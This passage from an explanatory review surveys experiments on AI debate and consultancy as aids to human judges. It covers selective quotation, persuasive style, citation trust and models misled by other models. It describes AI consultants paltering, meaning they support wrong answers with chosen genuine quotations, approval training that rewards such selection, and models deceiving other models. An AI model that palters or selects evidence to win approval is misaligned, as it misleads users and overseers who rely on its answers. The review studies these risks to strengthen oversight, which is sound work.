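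| Who argued | Judgements | One expert | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 250 | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 163 | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 953 | 78% | 88% |

Judges were more accurate after human debates than after hearing from a human consultant, who had no opponent. This was true even though the consultants showed them more genuine evidence, revealing 5.8% of the story on average compared with 3.5% for the debaters.

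Both teams looked for the causes of the judges' errors. With a single consultant, 74% of the errors in Khan and colleagues' study and 52% in Michael and colleagues' occurred because the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. With two opposing debaters, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations or left out important evidence (67% and 46% of errors, respectively).

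An opponent corrects a misleading selection only if it finds the decisive passage and shows it to the judge. In 2023, GPT-4 often failed to do this. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. GPT-4 was also poor at arguing for wrong answers. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges still chose correctly in 87% of sessions with GPT-4, but in only 60% with a human. This helps explain why GPT-4's debates gave judges no advantage.

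Even a skilled opponent may have nothing suitable to quote. In 26% of the debate errors that Khan and colleagues examined, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, as with the absent bounty hunters. They also warn that without a way to verify quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Both debaters in the experiment had the whole text, which was only about 7,000 tokens long, whereas two systems using the same search engine on the open web might both miss the evidence that a reader needs.

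Much of the benefit may come from seeing evidence for both answers rather than from the argument. Khan and colleagues' model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. This is consistent with the earlier finding that extracts helped people and arguments did not. Neither debate study gave human judges both sets of quotations without the arguments, so this explanation is untested for people.

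Competition may also improve what each side chooses to present. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to debate with models trained as consultants. In one test, each side made its case only once, so the judge saw the same format from both kinds of model. Judges were still more accurate with the models trained to debate.

### Debates without verified quotations

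Some newer experiments ask about real subjects on which people already have opinions, instead of using a verified text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people who accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and people who doubted it. Both groups judged claims more accurately with debate than with consultancy, and those who accepted the consensus benefited more.

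Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate readers started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve, and finished only modestly above it. Their gain is evidence that an opponent can change mistaken opinions, but their final accuracy was far below the 88% that judges reached with verified quotations. The lack of verified quotations may explain only part of this gap, because the topics and judges also differed.

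An opponent may also fail to protect readers from persuasive style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. Both sides had to keep to the facts of the story. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example with jargon, fallacies or extra length. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

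Two features of the design probably increased the effect. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language models and had pushed none the other way. They also did not change the opponent's speeches, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacies. The experiment shows that style can sway people who have the same facts, but it is weaker evidence about debates in which the other side can respond.

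### Noticing what is missing

Readers can often tell when a quotation fails to support a claim, but they find it much harder to notice that another quotation is missing. Khan and colleagues explain that a judge who asks a consultant for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. The theory of disclosure games predicts this difficulty. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

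The judges in these experiments also knew that a consultant was as likely to be arguing for the wrong answer as for the right one. People who use a chatbot usually assume that it is trying to give the right answer, so they have less reason to ask what it left out.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when a language model argued for the claims than when a person did. Readers may therefore be less protected by the difficulty of arguing for false claims. The models were also more persuasive overall, and the study suggests that the advantage of true claims may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

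### When approval rewards selection

Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. A consultant palters if it supports a wrong answer with genuine quotations and avoids the ones that would show the answer is wrong. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters see only the quotations the model picked, a well-chosen set could lead them to approve a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this kind of training.

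Khan and colleagues tested the effect of approval without retraining the model. They had the expert write several versions of each argument and kept the one another model rated most persuasive. The rater could not see the story, much like a person who approves an answer without checking its sources. With more versions to choose from, consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more persuasiveness than those arguing for the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, the same procedure raised accuracy because it improved arguments for the right answer more than arguments for the wrong one.

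Debaters selected in this way also used more verified quotations on average. Pressure to win approval can therefore increase the amount of genuine evidence, but whether this helps the reader depends on whether someone quotes the other side. The experiment does not measure paltering, because nobody counted how often a true quotation gave a false impression, and a consultant's arguments could also contain plain falsehoods. The judge in these comparisons was also a model, so the size of the effect may differ for human raters.

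### Citations, trust and checking

Most readers of AI answers see evidence as a link, which can raise their trust before they open it. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study, Sohn, Hong and Park summarise earlier work, including *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* by Ding and colleagues (2025). According to their summary, displaying a citation can raise trust even when the source is irrelevant, and people who check a mismatched source trust the answer much less. People who check may be more suspicious to begin with, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

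Sohn and colleagues tested whether people would check a chatbot's sources more often when its answers began with "I'm not sure". Six participants decided whether to accept the chatbot's answers to obscure quiz questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and every answer linked to a source that either supported it or was unrelated. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with the phrase and 30% of those without it. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

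The acceptance figures are hard to reconcile with the overall results. Participants accepted 55% of the answers across all trials with an unrelated source. If they accepted only 16% after opening the source, they must have accepted nearly every answer when they did not open it. The same calculation gives 62% for unopened matching sources, although participants could hardly have known whether a source matched without opening it. Because the study had only six participants, it is more useful as a reason to test such warnings on a larger scale than as evidence of how well they work.

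An irrelevant source is also the easiest kind of bad evidence to detect, because anyone who opens the link can see that it covers an unrelated subject. If a system has picked the three studies out of ten that favour a claim, each link leads to a real study that supports it, and checking all three would probably make the reader more confident. Checking a post-rationalised citation would probably have the same effect. Encouraging people to open sources therefore addresses citation errors, but not selection or unfaithfulness.

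### Guessing what a prototype model predicted

Readers of a prototype model's explanation may not be able to tell which property of a picture mattered. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, tried to solve this with ProtoConcepts, a modification of ProtoPNet and similar models. ProtoConcepts treats a prototype as a region of the network's internal space and illustrates it with several pieces of training photographs from that region instead of just one. If the pieces share only a shade of blue, the reader can infer that colour matters.

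The researchers tested this with ten photographs of birds. For each photograph, people saw the model's explanations for the two species it rated most probable and guessed which one the model had predicted. About 50 people took each version of the test. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where random guessing would give 50%. The difference was statistically significant, but ProtoPNet's score was not detectably better than chance.

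A score of 62.1% is equivalent to knowing the answer for about a quarter of the photographs and guessing the rest (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62). Even this may overstate people's understanding, because someone can pick the species whose pictures look more like the bird without knowing which features the network compared. If the network relied on traces of image compression, as some ProtoPNets did in an earlier experiment, the pictures could still lead people to the right species.

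The test is more informative when people fail. If they can't tell a model's prediction from its runner-up, the explanations give them little they can use, however convincing the pictures look. Success does not establish faithfulness, because a system could choose pictures to make its prediction easy to guess. ProtoConcepts also gives every piece inside a region the same similarity score, so a designer who shows only some of them has to choose which, and could pick those that make the explanation look most coherent.

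### Models as readers

Language models increasingly read evidence on people's behalf, as when they summarise search results or check another model's answer. In 2024, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* tested how convincing models find different texts by giving a model a disputed question with two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's win rate was how often the model's answer agreed with it, across many opposing paragraphs and in both orders. When asked directly, models could not predict how convincing a paragraph would be, so a model's stated opinion of a source may be a poor guide to how the source affects it.

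Models could be even easier to mislead when the other side had no chance to reply. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had models write explanations for wrong verdicts on exam answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20% after it read them. The models invented these explanations, so the debate experiments, where genuine quotations were available, are closer to a test of selected evidence. In those experiments, Khan and colleagues' model judges scored 48% with no help, 54% after hearing one consultant, and 76% after a debate. People did better in all three conditions.

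An opponent doesn't reliably help newer models either. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

A model can also turn balanced evidence into a one-sided answer by itself. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models claims with evidence for and against each one. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

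On 150 claims labelled "conflicting" in the dataset, the panel chose a side 18.7% of the time, and four newer models did so 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. They did this despite instructions not to and three examples of the correct label. The models chose a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient, so the cause may be a general tendency to give a verdict rather than a particular difficulty with conflicting evidence. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of the models' verdicts may be defensible.

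The models could often detect the conflict. When Xu asked two of them separately whether the evidence was materially two-sided, they answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side, and for under 12% of the claims on which choosing a side was correct. A system could therefore ask this question before asking for a verdict. The drawback is that when Xu had a model break its judgement into parts, it chose a side less often partly because it now labelled some one-sided evidence as conflicting.
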